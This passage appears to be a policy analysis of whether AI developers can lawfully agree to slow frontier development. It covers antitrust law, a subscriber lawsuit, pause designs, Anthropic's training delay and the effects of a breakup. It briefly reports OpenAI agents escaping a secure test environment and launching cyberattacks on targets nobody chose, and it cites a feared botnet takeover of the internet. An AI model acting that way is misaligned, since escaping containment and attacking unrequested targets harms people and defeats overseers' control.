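Competing developers could also slow down without merging, by agreeing on a common pace. In September 2026, leaders of four American AI companies publicly supported slower development, and within a week some of their customers sued the companies over it. A breakup would increase the number of companies that had to join any such agreement.

### From a petition to a lawsuit

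The Anthropic Institute had already written in June that it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* how unusual it was for a market leader to offer to stop developing its most profitable products. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it.

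OpenAI then slowed down on its own. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and parts of its other training, for at least two weeks, according to Forkast. In late September it paused training again after its agents escaped a secure test environment, Fortune reported.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak for researchers to learn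 much about their dangers. He wrote that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators about the same access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second step raised the antitrust problem. Amodei wrote that the government did not have to join the companies' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

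Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all responded favorably that day, though Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The response in Washington was less favorable. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law so they could collaborate. President Trump called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy."

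On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mainly through the exchange on September 12, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

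The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that they held similar opinions. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit accusing Bell's regional successors of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The companies had stayed out, but the complaint gave too little reason to think they had agreed to. The replies to Amodei suggest an agreement more strongly, since his competitors publicly endorsed his plan. But Huamani quotes Altman welcoming federal safety rules without promising anything about OpenAI's speed. There was also little visible slowdown that autumn, when Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released stronger models.

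The White House offered companies a voluntary accord instead of a waiver. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed it on September 29 and that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

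By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a law requiring risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside companies and limits on how quickly AI can be used to improve AI (Amodei, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that proposes this law, also says that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators and that the accord recommends similar steps for other companies.

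### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade." Courts usually apply the "rule of reason," weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, whatever the companies' reasons, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output.

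Suppose three developers each charge $20 a month and plan to release a better model in January. A developer that waits until July alone will lose customers to the other two. If all three agree to wait, none loses customers, and each subscriber pays $120 for six months of an older model. The companies can also save money by cutting research and development. OpenAI spent $19 billion on it in 2025, so cutting that by a fifth would have saved $3.8 billion. Companies could sign the same agreement whether they wanted more time for safety or higher profits.

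Felstead warns that a court might not accept safety as a defense. Professional engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in the companies' transactions. But a company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

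The features that would make a pause work also increase the legal risk. Developers would want written commitments, notification when a competitor's model failed a test, proof that others had stopped, and penalties for cheating. All of these would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. In it, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the other project would probably require that project's consent. The two companies would then have an agreement that limited output.

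### Which cooperation is probably lawful

The risk of a pause depends on its design. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose testing models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model failed would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. Everyone would resume once the models reached set safety thresholds. The table compares the four versions of their proposal, using Felstead's view of the legal risk.

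| Version | What would make developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | Moderate, because one company's failed test can still stop another's work |
| Collective agreement | Commitments to one another | High, because a court could condemn it automatically |
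| Legal requirement | The government | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Most other safety cooperation is easier to defend because it leaves each company free to develop and release what it likes. Felstead's examples include testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses, sharing alignment methods and setting common standards.

Two existing laws may help. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects qualifying joint research by subjecting it to the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to actual harm. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a pause unless Congress changed it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. Felstead thinks this law might already cover some AI safety research but recommends an explicit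 exemption.

Legal uncertainty can discourage even lawful cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that developers worry about attracting regulators' attention and that Anthropic has asked for official guidance. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into possible replacements. Meanwhile, companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

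Some cooperation already works. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead suggests the companies may have feared that sharing unreleased models would attract regulators. On December 5, 2026, they published a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, saying they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found and were adding safeguards against new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the research.

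Companies can also copy one another without agreeing to anything, as they did with scaling policies. Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He writes that the other companies usually become much more interested in a practice after a few candidates cite it. Such copying carries little antitrust risk, but companies are unlikely to give up a lead this way.

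### Who should set the pace

Supporters of coordination argue that competition leaves each developer with no good way to slow down alone. Each may believe it is more careful than the others and so continue. Felstead cites the 2023 open letter that asked all laboratories to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial position and the United States' lead.

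That commercial benefit makes critics suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was in the lead when he proposed the slowdown.

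Smaller developers have another reason to worry, since a freeze could protect today's leaders from being overtaken. Anthropic answers that it would limit only the most capable models and leave followers free to catch up. California's AI safety law, SB 53, makes a similar distinction by exempting smaller companies from its main requirements.

Under Anthropic's version, the leaders would sacrifice some or all of their lead. Suppose they slow to half their normal speed while a follower four months behind continues at full speed. The follower will catch up after eight months, when the best model is four months behind its original schedule. After that, the frontier will return to full speed unless the limit also applies to the follower.

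American companies could not make that decision for a Chinese follower. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, while Epoch AI's recent average is four months. On the same assumptions, even a 12-month lead would allow only a year of delay before China caught up. But Chinese developers learn partly from American ones, so they might slow down too, which could extend the delay.

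In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligent AI safe would require many years of slowdown, more than an American agreement could provide. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research soon and negotiate with China. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable.

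These people disagree less about legislation than about private agreements. Felstead wants only a narrow exemption, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion, but he considers a law requiring pauses the cleanest solution. The plaintiffs do not oppose regulation, and Amodei now asks for it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's view that a federal law should set minimum standards and leave companies liable for the harm they cause. However, he thinks even Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low.

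### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has also slowed part of its work without an agreement. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. One commenter there says that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

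Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low partly because Anthropic's other research continues. If Anthropic divides its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, about nine-tenths of its research can continue normally, and it can use the chips reserved for the delayed run for experiments. The run that starts in January can also use anything researchers learn during the delay, so the model may be better than one started in November.

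Anthropic's competitors also keep working. Suppose OpenAI releases a model every January and July, Anthropic releases one every April and October, and each new model is three months of progress ahead of the last. If Anthropic's April model is delayed until mid-May, the best available model scores about 3.5 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index for six weeks than it would have otherwise. The frontier is then back on schedule, and OpenAI releases its July model as planned.

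The delay could still hurt Anthropic's competitive position. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress amounts to about 1.6 points, which could be enough to put Anthropic behind OpenAI. A pause by one developer can therefore change which company leads without much effect on how good the best model is.

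Requiring developers to wait before using a new model to help build better ones could have a larger effect. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that a law could start with 60 to 90 days. The table shows the AI Futures Project's median estimates, which it describes as highly uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
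|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These estimates assume the rule stays in force while AI increasingly speeds up its own development. The 60-to-90-day estimate also assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even the 14-day version has more effect than the six-week training delay because it applies again to each new model and slows the research itself.

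### How a breakup would affect cooperation

A company can slow its own research without agreeing on anything with a competitor, so OpenAI could halve its research with little antitrust risk. But if a court had divided OpenAI into two competing laboratories, they would have to agree on the same slowdown, and a court could treat that agreement as an illegal limit on output.

More developers would also make a wider agreement harder to reach. Competition authorities favor having many competitors partly because large groups find it harder to maintain a cartel, and safety agreements are harder to maintain for the same reason. Three developers checking on one another directly have three relationships to manage, and splitting each developer in two would raise that to 15. A shared auditor would need only six contracts, but it would still have twice as many laboratories to inspect.

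If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 73 percent with three developers and 53 percent with six. In practice their decisions would be linked. A developer might keep its promise because the others were keeping theirs, or abandon it as soon as one of them cheated.

Executives might also avoid talking to competitors after a court breaks up their company, as some readers of the DeepMind proposal feared. A judge could reduce this risk by listing permitted safety cooperation in the breakup order, or by letting the successor companies jointly own a safety laboratory.

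Bellcore is a partial precedent for a joint laboratory, and its owners became less willing to share research once they began to compete. The successors to an AI developer would compete from the first day, so their laboratory might have trouble even sooner. It would probably work best on problems whose solutions gave neither company an advantage, such as testing whether models could help someone build a biological weapon.

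Dividing a company would also split its safety team. Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers and needs 20 of them to test each new model, leaving 80 for other work. After an even split, each successor has 50 researchers and still needs 20 for tests, so together they have only 60 left for other work. They could share results at first, because both would begin with the same model. As their models diverged, each would need its own tests and outside evaluators.

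Some of that repeated testing would be useful. A second team might notice a problem the first had missed, and it would have less reason to protect the other company's release date. A researcher who thought one successor was reckless could move to the other. Amodei's method of spreading good practices through recruitment could also work better if more companies competed for the same people, as long as the successors could afford the practices.

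A breakup would therefore make an agreed slowdown harder to arrange, though it could bring more independent checks on each model. The breakup would matter less if Congress required developers to slow down, because a law could cover six American laboratories as easily as three, and they would not need one another's consent.
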